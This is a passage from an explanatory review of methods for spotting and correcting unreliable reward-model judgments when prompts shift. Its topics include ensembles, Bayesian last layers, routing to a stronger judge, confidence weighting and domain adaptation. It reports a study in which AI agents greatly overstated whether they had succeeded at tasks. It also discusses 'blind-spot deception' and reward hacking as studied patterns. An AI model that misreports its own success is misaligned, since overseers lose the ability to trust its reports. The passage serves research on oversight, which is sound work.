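LeVine and colleagues measured detection with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen familiar pair. A detector that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

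| What was translated | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The last column describes a strict threshold, but the paper doesn't define which group counts as positive. If it is the English pairs, as is usual, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts 71.5% of the pairs with translated prompts. If it is the translated pairs, a threshold that flags 95% of them also flags 71.5% of the English pairs. Either way, the energy score is a weak detector of a change in the prompts.

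These figures measure how well the score detects translation, not how well it detects errors. A language identification program would spot a German post almost every time, so the energy score would be useful mainly for shifts that nobody anticipated. The energy score detected scrambled text better than the reward model's own confidence did. It worked better as the scrambling got heavier, but the reward model's confidence was least trustworthy on lightly scrambled responses.

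### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same set of labels, but with different random seeds or on different samples of that set. Their disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty because it tends to grow where the training data don't determine which response in a pair is better.

Ensemble members can differ a lot even when they share most of their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten output heads to one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained them on the same preference data. The heads' scores for the same responses varied substantially, and constant offsets between heads could not explain the variation.

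Offsets between members' scores can still make an ensemble look uncertain when its members agree. For example, if one member scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11, both give A a 73% chance of winning, but the standard deviation of A's scores is 7.1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by a team at ETH Zurich, avoids this problem by training its ensembles of reward heads with a penalty that keeps scores centered on zero. A developer who can't retrain the members can instead use the standard deviation of the gap between A's and B's scores, which is zero in this example because the gap is 1 for both members.

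### A Bayesian last layer

A full ensemble multiplies the cost of training. If the developer can read the reward model's hidden states, a cheaper method puts the uncertainty in the last layer alone. Instead of one set of weights for h, the vector that summarizes a prompt and response, a Bayesian last layer estimates a whole range of weights that would fit the training labels. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a response's score is

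uncertainty = √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h)

H = λI + Σ (h_preferred − h_rejected)(h_preferred − h_rejected)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. H records how much the training pairs varied in each direction. Suppose h has two entries, and H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the training pairs differed only in the first entry. A response at (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

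The formula can assign as much uncertainty to a prompt on a familiar subject as to one on a new subject. H contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so anything the two summaries share cancels out. If some entries of h encode only the subject of the prompt, training on that subject doesn't lower the uncertainty in those directions. Applying the formula to the difference h(A) − h(B) would avoid this problem.

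The method also depends on what information the network encodes in h. If h is nearly the same for questions about locks as for questions about carpets, the Bayesian layer will assign them nearly the same uncertainty.

### What RewardUQ compared

*RewardUQ* tested four methods:

| Method | How it produces a spread of scores |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 small networks read the same frozen hidden states |
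| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of added weights change the language model itself |
| Dropout with DPO | One DPO-trained model scores each response 20 times, with random parts of its last hidden state switched off |
| Bayesian last layer | The formula above |

Each method gives each response a score and an uncertainty, which the team combined into an interval of score ± β × uncertainty. A judgment counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. For example, with β = 2, scores of 2 and 1, and an uncertainty of 0.2 each, the intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the judgment is confident. With an uncertainty of 0.3 each, the intervals overlap, so the judgment is not confident.

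This sorts the test pairs into four groups, because a judgment can be confident or not and right or wrong. The team combined them into a ranking score:

ranking score = confident and right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Suppose a method judges 1,000 pairs and gets 800 right. It is confident in 400 of the correct judgments and 20 of the 200 wrong ones. Its ranking score is 400/840 − 20/360, or 0.42. A developer might care more about a simpler figure, the share of confident judgments that are wrong, which is 20 of 420 (4.8%).

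No method was best in every setting. Results depended most on the language model's size and starting point. The team started from either ordinary Qwen3 models or Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from Skywork most helped the Bayesian layer and the small heads, which both rely on frozen hidden states. When starting from ordinary Qwen3, these two did worse than the adapters and dropout. The Bayesian layer had the best ranking score in most settings but trailed the small heads after training on UltraFeedback. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the team attributes to overconfidence.

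A method could do well on the ranking score even if it gave every response the same uncertainty. Its intervals would then overlap exactly when the gap between two responses' scores was small, so the method would reduce to a threshold on that gap. *RewardUQ* doesn't include a plain score gap among its methods, so its results don't show how much the uncertainty estimates add beyond the gap itself.

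The tests also don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar prompts. The team trained on UltraFeedback, Skywork's preference data or the Tulu 3 data and tested on RewardBench, which changes the prompts, responses and labels together. The main results have no matching test on familiar prompts, so they can't show whether confident errors are more common on unfamiliar ones. They are best read as advice on how to build an uncertainty estimate, including the advice to start from a good reward model, which takes little extra work.

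### Distance from labeled examples

Another use of hidden states is to check how far a response lies from examples that the developer understands. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench from responses with labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each of the six properties, they grouped the hidden states of labeled examples into clusters and computed the center of each. The detector is the distance from a new response's hidden state to the nearest center:

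distance = smallest value of ‖h − c‖ over all centers c

They treat a large distance as a sign that the reward relies on none of the known properties, but a large distance does not establish this. The reward depends only on the part of h that lines up with the last layer's weights, so a response can lie far from every center in a direction that has no effect on its score.

Wang and colleagues trained a policy after discarding every sampled response whose distance exceeded 140. It won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting model, as judged by GPT-4. A policy trained on all samples won about 57%, and one trained after discarding the same number at random won 54.3%, so using fewer samples does not explain the gain.

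However, the win rates come from one training run per method, and nobody checked whether the discarded rewards were wrong. Removing distant responses may instead have helped by keeping the policy close to ordinary text. The threshold of 140 also can't be assumed to work for another reward model, whose hidden states may be on a different scale.

### Reward models that predict their own variance

A developer who can train the reward model can make it output a range of plausible scores for each response. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model on human ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute. The predicted variance is meant to capture noise in the ratings. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the team trained three such models and took the largest gap between their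 scores.

They used arithmetic as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, since language models were known to be poor at it. Both the predicted variance and the gap between models were clearly higher on arithmetic prompts. In a second test, on 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy rose when they removed the judgments with high uncertainty. Both results are encouraging, but the first test didn't measure whether the most uncertain arithmetic judgments were the wrong ones, and the second used prompts from the same source as validation data. Neither test shows whether uncertainty separates right judgments from wrong ones within an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

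Lou and colleagues preferred one training loss for its better uncertainty estimates, but a different loss gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, by 1.2 points with one base model and 2.3 with the other.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the variance from ordinary preference labels, without attribute ratings. The model, PURM, gives each response a normal distribution of scores with mean μ and standard deviation s. It computes the probability that response A beats response B by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over a score gap with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². A smaller variance lowers the training loss when the means favor the preferred response. When they favor the other response, a larger variance lowers the loss by moving the prediction toward 50%, so the variance grows on pairs that the model keeps getting wrong.

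PURM doesn't use the variance directly as its uncertainty. It measures how much two responses' distributions overlap:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

Two distributions with means of 2 and 1 have an overlap of 0.88 if both standard deviations are 1, and 0.14 if both are 0.25. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with many other responses, most of them to other prompts.

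This definition can mislead because a response whose score is far from all the others overlaps with few of them, so PURM counts it as certain. If the reward model mistakenly gives an unfamiliar response an extremely high score, the mistake makes the score look reliable. The average also compares scores for responses to different prompts, although preference labels don't put those scores on a common scale.

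Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that PURM's average uncertainty was higher on five specialized datasets than on ordinary chat: two on math, one on law, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. An ensemble of five standard reward models had about the same uncertainty on all of them as on chat. Unlike most of the tests above, this one covers several kinds of unfamiliar prompt, but it compares whole datasets and doesn't check single judgments. Overlap, which PURM uses to measure uncertainty, will also be high on a dataset whose responses all get similar scores, even if the reward model is reliable on that subject. The ensemble's disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of raw scores, so offsets between its members may have hidden real differences between datasets.

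A second experiment reversed some of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose as the reversed share approached half, then fell as reversed labels became the majority. A measure of label noise should behave this way, but it also means that a reward model trained on consistently wrong labels will have uncertainty as low as one trained on correct labels.

### When the student is sure and its labeler was not

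In a weak-to-strong setup, the developer can compare the student's confidence scores with those of its labeler. Osooli and colleagues use the term "blind-spot deception" for cases where the student is confidently wrong and the labeler was unsure. The term describes a statistical pattern and does not require that the model intend to mislead anyone.

For each pair, let C be the probability that a model gives to the response with the gold label, computed from how likely the model finds each response per token. With a threshold τ, the measure is

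blind-spot rate = (errors with C(student) < 0.5 − τ and |C(labeler) − 0.5| < τ) / (all the student's errors)

Most of the analysis used τ = 0.25. At that value, an error counts if the student gave the correct response less than 0.25 and the labeler was unsure, which is defined broadly as giving that response between 0.25 and 0.75.

The labeler was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was one with 8 billion. Two training methods for each model and two datasets gave eight settings. The blind-spot rate was 45.7% in one setting and between 0.2% and 16.2% in the other seven. Its rank correlation with the variance of the student's scores was 0.93 across all eight settings and 0.89 without the 45.7% one. Part of this correlation is probably automatic, since a student whose confidence stays close to 50% can't make confident errors. Higher variance also didn't always mean a higher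 blind-spot rate. On HH-RLHF, the setting with the highest variance had a rate of 7.3%, while another with less variance had 16.2%.

None of the students in this experiment did much better than guessing, even without a distribution shift. By this measure of preference, they were wrong on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 held-out pairs.

The inequality behind their upper limit on the student's squared error is correct, but the reported values don't limit its error against human labels. In one setting the reported limit is 0.053, yet the student was wrong on 2,494 of 5,000 pairs. Each wrong judgment gives the preferred response a probability below 0.5, so its squared error is at least 0.25, and the average over all pairs must be at least about 0.125. The mismatch arises because the team substituted the labeler's own confidence for the true reward when estimating the labeler's squared error.

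On new prompts without gold labels, a developer can't compute the blind-spot rate, because it requires knowing which judgments are errors. The developer can only list the pairs on which the labeler had low confidence and the student has high confidence. That list is worth checking, but it will also include pairs where the student improved on its labeler.

### When every model makes the same mistake

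Five reward models with a common bias can agree on a wrong answer, just as weak labelers can. Let each model's error in the score gap have a variance of 1, and let a share ρ of that variance come from an error common to all five. As ρ grows, the expected variance between the models, 1 − ρ, falls, while the expected squared error of their average, ρ + (1 − ρ)/5, rises.

| Shared part of the error (ρ) | Disagreement between models | Squared error of their average |
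|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The ensemble looks more certain as its average gets less accurate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also warns about shared errors and cites a 2022 result by Gleave and Irving. They used ensembles of language reward models to choose which examples to label next, and did no better than random selection.

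Using several types of detector may not help, because the energy score, a Bayesian last layer and the distance from labeled examples can all depend on the same hidden states. If those states represent the lock question as an ordinary household question, all three detectors may classify it as familiar. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the judgment is sound. Even reward models built from separately pretrained language models may learn the same errors from their preference labels. A detector that uses only the text, such as a program that sorts prompts by subject, at least doesn't depend on the reward model's hidden states.

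### Choosing a threshold

Even a detector that works must trade missed errors against false alarms. Suppose a reward model judges 10,000 comparisons on new prompts and gets 30% wrong. Suppose also that a detector separates wrong judgments from right ones as well as the energy score separated translated pairs from English ones. This assumption is generous, because finding errors is a different task from detecting translated pairs. The table uses AUROCs of 63% and 77%, plus 90% for a much better detector, and assumes that detector scores follow two normal curves of equal width.

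| AUROC for errors | Errors caught | Comparisons flagged | Correct judgments flagged | Errors missed | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 50% | 3,740 | 2,240 | 1,500 | 24% |
| 63% | 90% | 8,240 | 5,540 | 300 | 17% |
| 77% | 50% | 2,540 | 1,040 | 1,500 | 20% |
| 77% | 90% | 6,860 | 4,160 | 300 | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 1,740 | 240 | 1,500 | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 4,790 | 2,090 | 300 | 6% |

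The weakest detector has to flag 37% of all comparisons to catch half of the errors, and 24% of the remaining judgments are still wrong. To catch 90% of the errors, the developer would have to distrust more than four fifths of the data, so it would be simpler to distrust every judgment on the new kind of prompt.

A threshold that suits familiar prompts may not suit new ones. If the detector's scores on new prompts are all higher by one standard deviation, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar comparisons will flag about 26% of new ones, whether or not the reward model makes more errors there. Without gold labels, the developer can set the threshold only by how many flagged comparisons they have the time or money to handle, for example by sending them to a better labeler or giving them less weight in training.

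Developers can check whether the detector is worth using by having experts label a small sample of the new comparisons. The sample should be random, because the errors the detector misses are among the comparisons it didn't flag. Suppose experts label 300 comparisons and find 90 errors. If the detector's AUROC is 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is enough to distinguish it from the 50% of a useless detector. The developer should also compute the AUROC of the plain score gap, which requires no extra work, and keep the more elaborate detector only if it does better.

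## Getting better labels where the signal is uncertain

Once a detector has flagged a comparison, the developer can pay for a better label or keep the existing one and give it less weight in training. Paying for a new label helps only if the new labeler is right more often on the flagged pairs than the reward model, and reducing the weight helps only if wrong labels tend to come with low confidence. Both conditions can fail on unfamiliar prompts.

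Leike and colleagues suggested deferring to a person when the signal is uncertain, but they thought the uncertainty estimates available in 2018 weren't good enough to handle unfamiliar inputs reliably.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A large language model can now replace the human labeler. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. R1 is slow and expensive because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so it judges only the pairs the reward model is uncertain about.

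Their reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs one score gap. They built it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 6,766 human comparisons. Its uncertainty works much like the Bayesian last layer described earlier:

u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀSφ)

S⁻¹ = τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ

φ is a vector of 4,096 random features computed from the hidden state of the whole pair. The sum runs over the training pairs, pᵢ is the predicted probability for training pair i, and τ is a small constant. The term φᵀSφ is small when many training pairs have similar features, so u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and higher for unfamiliar ones.

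If u is at or below a threshold, the system uses the reward model's score gap. Otherwise, R1 judges the pair. In policy training, R1's verdict counts as a gap of 2 in favor of the winner, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, or as a gap of 0 for a tie. With a threshold of 1.35, for example, the system uses the reward model for a pair with φᵀSφ = 0.05 (u = 1.22) and R1 for a pair with φᵀSφ = 0.10 (u = 1.41).

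Xu and colleagues tested whether u selects the right pairs by also sending R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They made this comparison on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark where response style can mislead a reward model.

| Benchmark | Share sent to R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
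| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of the improvement from sending all of them. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44.1% achieved 69% of the improvement from sending all pairs.

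The advantage over random routing is smaller when measured by time instead of calls, because R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, R1 took 540 seconds to judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs, which gave 90.6% accuracy. In 541 seconds, it could judge a random 42.5% of the pairs, which gave 89.1%. The advantage is therefore 1.5 points for equal time, compared with 2.4 points for an equal number of calls.

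### Where the judge was better

The method assumes the judge is reliable where the reward model is not. The results by category support this mainly for math and code. The last two columns are for the largest shares below 100% in the table above.

| Pairs | Reward model alone | R1 alone | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench chat | 95.8% | 95.5% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
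| RewardBench hard chat | 73.8% | 85.8% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| RewardBench safety | 89.4% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| RewardBench reasoning | 90.0% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 91.9% |
| RM-Bench chat | 67.1% | 76.8% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| RM-Bench math | 59.5% | 95.7% | 83.5% | 76.8% |
| RM-Bench code | 54.2% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 69.9% |
| RM-Bench safety | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 91.6% |

R1 was no better than the reward model on RewardBench's ordinary chat and only slightly better on safety. Routing can still help if the two make different mistakes, as the 98.3% on chat suggests. But on RewardBench safety, sending R1 the uncertain pairs helped less than sending it random ones. The difference is small, but it suggests that the reward model was confident about many of the safety pairs it got wrong.

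Sending 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to R1 raised average accuracy by 13.9 points, so R1 must have been about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on those pairs. By the same calculation, R1 would have been about 11 points more accurate on the remaining pairs, so the reward model's confident judgments still included many errors that R1 could have corrected.

Both benchmarks differ from the reward model's small training dataset, but they may not be out of distribution for R1. Some prompts are hard for both the reward model and R1, such as the real clinical questions on which model judges often disagreed with specialists. On such prompts, the router would replace one unreliable label with another and treat the new one as 88% certain.

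### The effect on the trained policy

Xu and colleagues used the router to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 UltraFeedback prompts. The model generated four responses to each prompt, which form six pairs. The training signal for each response was its average score gap to the other three. The table shows win rates against versions of GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks.

| Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
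|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Uncertain, 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Random, 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing in all six comparisons, but it beat the reward model alone by at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, where each win rate has a margin of error of about 2 points. R1 is the better judge overall, yet sending it 6.4% of pairs at random lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.6 points, so differences of this size may be noise. The evidence that routing improves the policy is therefore only suggestive, although the gains in label accuracy are well supported. The researchers also did not choose the training prompts to be unfamiliar.

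Xu and colleagues used each R1 verdict once and didn't retrain the reward model on it, but in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025) use new labels to improve both the policy and the reward model. They find likely misjudgments with an energy-based score and ask an oracle (a trusted source of labels) about them. They report that the reward model did better on RewardBench and the policy did better on LM Eval Harness, a collection of language model tests.

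But the energy score detected translated prompts poorly in the experiment by LeVine and colleagues. It may also miss pairs that look familiar but that the reward model ranks incorrectly, and the oracle would then never label them.

### A judge has to know when to ask

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers AI judges that can ask for further guidance. It argues that such a judge needs calibrated uncertainty to recognize when it needs guidance, and that language models are inconsistent at reporting their uncertainty. The same calibration is needed whenever a cheaper labeler passes pairs to a more expensive one. The reward model has to pick out the pairs that should go to R1, and R1 would have to pick out those that need an expert.

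There is some evidence that models are bad at judging how confident they should be. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated whether they had succeeded at a task they had just finished. Gemini agents predicted success 77% of the time on average but succeeded 22% of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, but they remained overconfident. Assessing one's own work differs from choosing between two responses, so these figures don't directly apply to preference judges, but they are a reason to check a judge's stated confidence before relying on it.

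One alternative is to show the judge each pair in both orders and send an expert the pairs where the verdict changes. Ties could also go to the expert, since Xu and colleagues told R1 to declare a tie only if it couldn't tell the responses apart. Neither method catches a judge that consistently picks the wrong response.

### Giving doubtful labels less weight

If no better judge is affordable, the developer can make uncertain labels count for less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply the training loss of each pair by a weight based on the weak labeler's scores:

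weight = 2 × [σ(score of preferred − score of rejected) − 0.5]

If the labeler gives each response in a pair a 50% probability of being better, the pair gets a weight of 0 and drops out of training. A probability of 73% for one response gives a weight of 0.46, and 95% gives 0.90.

The labelers, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, each learned from the human labels for 30% of a dataset, then labeled the other 70% for a larger student. The main experiments used DPO and two of its variants on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. The metric was how often a separate reward model scored the student's response higher after preference training than before.

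Averaged over all 18 combinations in the main comparison, the students reached 69.1% with weighted weak labels, 65.7% with unweighted ones, and 65.8% with human labels for the same pairs. Weighted weak labels therefore gained 3.4 percentage points over unweighted ones and 3.3 over human labels. The paper describes these gains as about 5%, which is the relative improvement.

Weighting may not explain all of the gain over unweighted labels, because the two versions used different labelers. The unweighted version followed Tao and Li in using an implicit reward, which agreed with human labels on about 55% of pairs in tests on HH-RLHF and its two subsets. The weighted version used explicit scores, which agreed on about 65%.

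A more informative comparison used the same labeler throughout. Students trained on all of its labels averaged 63.8%, and those trained on only the most confident 30% averaged 68.5%, so confidence helped identify good labels, at least on familiar data. Letting the weights fall to zero also helped. When Afzali and colleagues weighted each pair by the labeler's probability itself, which never drops below 0.5, the average was 69.4%, compared with 72.7% for their formula.

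### When the labeler is confidently wrong

Weighting improves the labels only if correct labels have a higher average weight than wrong ones. In the invented example below, a labeler prefers the more complete answer, which is usually the better one for household questions but not for questions about locks.

| Prompts | Correct labels | Average weight if correct | Average weight if wrong | Share of total weight on correct labels |
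|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household questions | 65% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Questions about locks | 30% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18% |

Weighting labels by the labeler's confidence makes the problem of poor labels worse on the lock questions, because the labeler is most confident when comparing a complete set of instructions with a short refusal.

Afzali and colleagues' main experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because the labeler's training pairs and the pairs it labeled were random parts of the same dataset. In a further experiment, they changed the mix of prompts in the labeler's training data, and weighting only slightly reduced the resulting drop in scores. When 20% of the training pairs came from the harmlessness data instead of half, the student's harmlessness score fell by 4.4 points with weighting and 4.9 points without it. When helpfulness data was scarce instead, the helpfulness score fell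 by 3.1 points with weighting and 4.1 points without it.

It also failed under response shift. In this test, the labeler judged new responses that the student wrote during training.

| Source of labels for the student's new responses | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labeler, weighted | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Weak labeler, unweighted | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Separate reward model of similar size | 85.3% | 66.9% |

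On TL;DR, both students trained by the weak labeler had win rates below 50%, meaning the separate reward model usually preferred their responses from before this training. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the labeler had learned only from older responses. On HH-RLHF, the student did better when the weak labeler judged the dataset's own responses instead, with a win rate of 61.3%. The main results list 73.3% for what appears to be the same setting, so the size of the loss from the shift is uncertain.

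A developer can test for misplaced confidence by collecting a few hundred gold labels on the new prompts and comparing the average weight of the weak labeler's correct labels with that of its wrong ones. If the wrong labels have as much weight or more, weighting won't help on those prompts.

### Learning which labelers to trust

If several labelers contribute, the developer can estimate how far to trust each one. RAVEN's weights can't fall below zero, so the best it can do with a labeler that is usually wrong is to ignore it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present TriTrust, which can also invert a labeler's choices. It learns a trust value α for each labeler along with the reward model:

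P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(α · [r(A) − r(B)])

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that a labeler with α = 1 will choose A 73% of the time. For α = 0 the figure is 50%, so the reward model learns nothing from that labeler's choices. For α = −1 it is 27%, so a vote for B counts as evidence for A.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine which version is right. TriTrust starts with equal trust in every labeler and all rewards at zero, so the majority determines the sign. In simulations with three reliable labelers and one that tended to choose the worse option, it found the correct sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeler and three adversarial ones, it never did.

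Hosseini and colleagues also tested TriTrust on simulated robot control, where one of four labelers was adversarial. In a task of sweeping an object into a target, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. The best other preference-based method succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust. They did not test TriTrust on language models.

TriTrust gives each labeler a single trust value for all prompts. A labeler that is right on 80% of familiar pairs and 30% of unfamiliar ones would keep a positive value as long as most pairs are familiar, so TriTrust would still rely on its labels for unfamiliar pairs, where they are usually wrong. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting the labels of someone who persistently disagrees can override a legitimate minority view.

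Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply a related idea to language models. They estimate the probability that each label is correct:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Here η is the labeler's estimated reliability, and p is the probability the policy being trained currently gives the labeler's choice. If η is 0.7 and p is 0.73, w is 0.86. With η still at 0.7 but p at 0.1, w falls to 0.21, and training mostly pushes the policy toward the opposite choice. The labeler's new estimated reliability is the average w of its labels.

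The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points. But p comes from the policy being trained, so if the policy is confidently wrong on an unfamiliar prompt, the method would treat a correct label as probably mistaken.

### What a label budget buys

Suppose a developer has 10,000 uncertain pairs from a new kind of prompt, and the reward model is right on 60% of them, which leaves 4,000 errors. The prices below are invented, and the 90% accuracy for experts is an assumption. The weak labeler's accuracy is close to that of Qwen2.5-0.5B on its own datasets, and the strong judge's is close to that of R1 on the hardest part of RM-Bench.

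| Labeler | Price per label | Accuracy | Cost for all pairs | Errors removed | Errors removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $0.0001 | 63% | $1 | 300 | 300 |
| Strong judge | $0.02 | 78% | $200 | 1,800 | 9 |
| Expert | $5 | 90% | $50,000 | 3,000 | 0.06 |

The weak model removes the most errors per dollar but leaves 3,700 of the 4,000 errors. Its price also excludes training. If it first needed 1,000 expert labels, it would remove about 0.06 errors per dollar, no better than the experts. The strong judge removes six times as many errors as the weak model for $199 more. Using experts instead of the judge removes another 1,200 errors, at about $42 per additional error.

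The ranking depends on how accurate each labeler is on the new prompts. If accuracy were only 45% for the weak model, 62% for the judge and 88% for experts, the weak model would add 1,500 errors. The judge would remove only 200, or one per dollar spent, while experts would still remove 2,800.

It therefore makes sense to start by paying for an audit. Expert labels for 200 randomly chosen pairs would cost $1,000. If the judge and the reward model disagree on 40% of those pairs, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 8 points, which is small enough to confirm an 18-point advantage but not a 2-point one.

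If the audit supports the first set of accuracies, the developer might have $2,000 left to spend:

| Use of $2,000 | Errors removed |
|---|---|
| 400 expert labels | 120 |
| Judge on all pairs, 360 expert labels on random pairs | 1,843 |
| Judge on all pairs, 360 expert labels on pairs where the judge is right half the time | 1,944 |

In the last two rows, a judge that can identify its own doubtful cases lets the same 360 expert labels remove 144 errors instead of 43.

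After the judge has labeled the uncertain pairs, lowering the threshold so that it also labels more of the confident ones may be a better use of money than paying experts. Suppose the reward model was confident on another 20,000 pairs and 85% accurate on them. A judge that is right on 88% of these would remove 600 errors for $400, or about $0.67 per error. An expert costs $12.50 per error removed, even on the judge's doubtful cases. The judge is the better choice only if an audit of the confident pairs confirms that it is more accurate on them than the reward model.

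## Adapting the reward model or limiting reliance on it

If an audit shows that no affordable labeler is more accurate than the reward model on the new prompts, sending uncertain pairs out for relabeling won't help. The developer can instead adapt the reward model with unlabeled examples, choose a kind of reward model that transfers better, or give doubtful scores less influence over the policy.

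### Matching new prompts to labeled ones

Unlabeled examples are easy to collect, since users supply the prompts and a language model can write the responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which, unlike ANCHOR, trains on data from the new domain. It combines preference labels from one domain (the source) with unlabeled examples from the new one (the target).

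The language model inside the reward model summarizes each prompt and response as a vector, and two small networks read that vector. One computes the reward. The other, the domain critic, outputs a number that should be high for source examples and low for target examples. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold the language model fixed and train the critic to widen the gap between its average outputs on source and target examples. A penalty stops the output from changing too steeply, so that the gap estimates the Wasserstein distance. This is how far, on average, one set of vectors would have to move to match the other.
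2. Hold the critic fixed and change the language model so that the gap shrinks.
3. Train the reward on the source labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Steps 2 and 3 together minimize

loss = preference loss + λ · [average critic output on source − average critic output on target]

with λ set to 0.01. If this works, a good answer in Korean gets a vector close to that of a good answer in English, and a reward learned from English labels scores both highly.

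Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in four settings. The first three rows below give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Labeled source → unlabeled target | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit posts → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Formal rewrites of posts → original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
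| 10 safety comparisons → the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student essays → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL closed the whole gap to target-trained models across languages, but only about 14% of the gap on essays. A simpler method did slightly better on essays, with a correlation of 0.562. It added a loss for predicting the text of preferred source responses and used no target data.

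DIAL did best in the least demanding settings. The Korean, Thai and Chinese examples were machine translations of the English dataset, so the better answer in each pair was the same in every language. The ten safety comparisons came from the same dataset as the target, so that setting tests learning from few labels rather than prompt shift. Only the essay setting changes the task, but its scores came from two separate competitions, so the scoring standard may have changed too.

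### When matching the domains makes things worse

DIAL's theoretical guarantee is an upper limit on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

where K limits how fast the reward can change as the input changes. The proof assumes that one true reward function applies to both domains. If the domains call for different preferences, the limit no longer holds.

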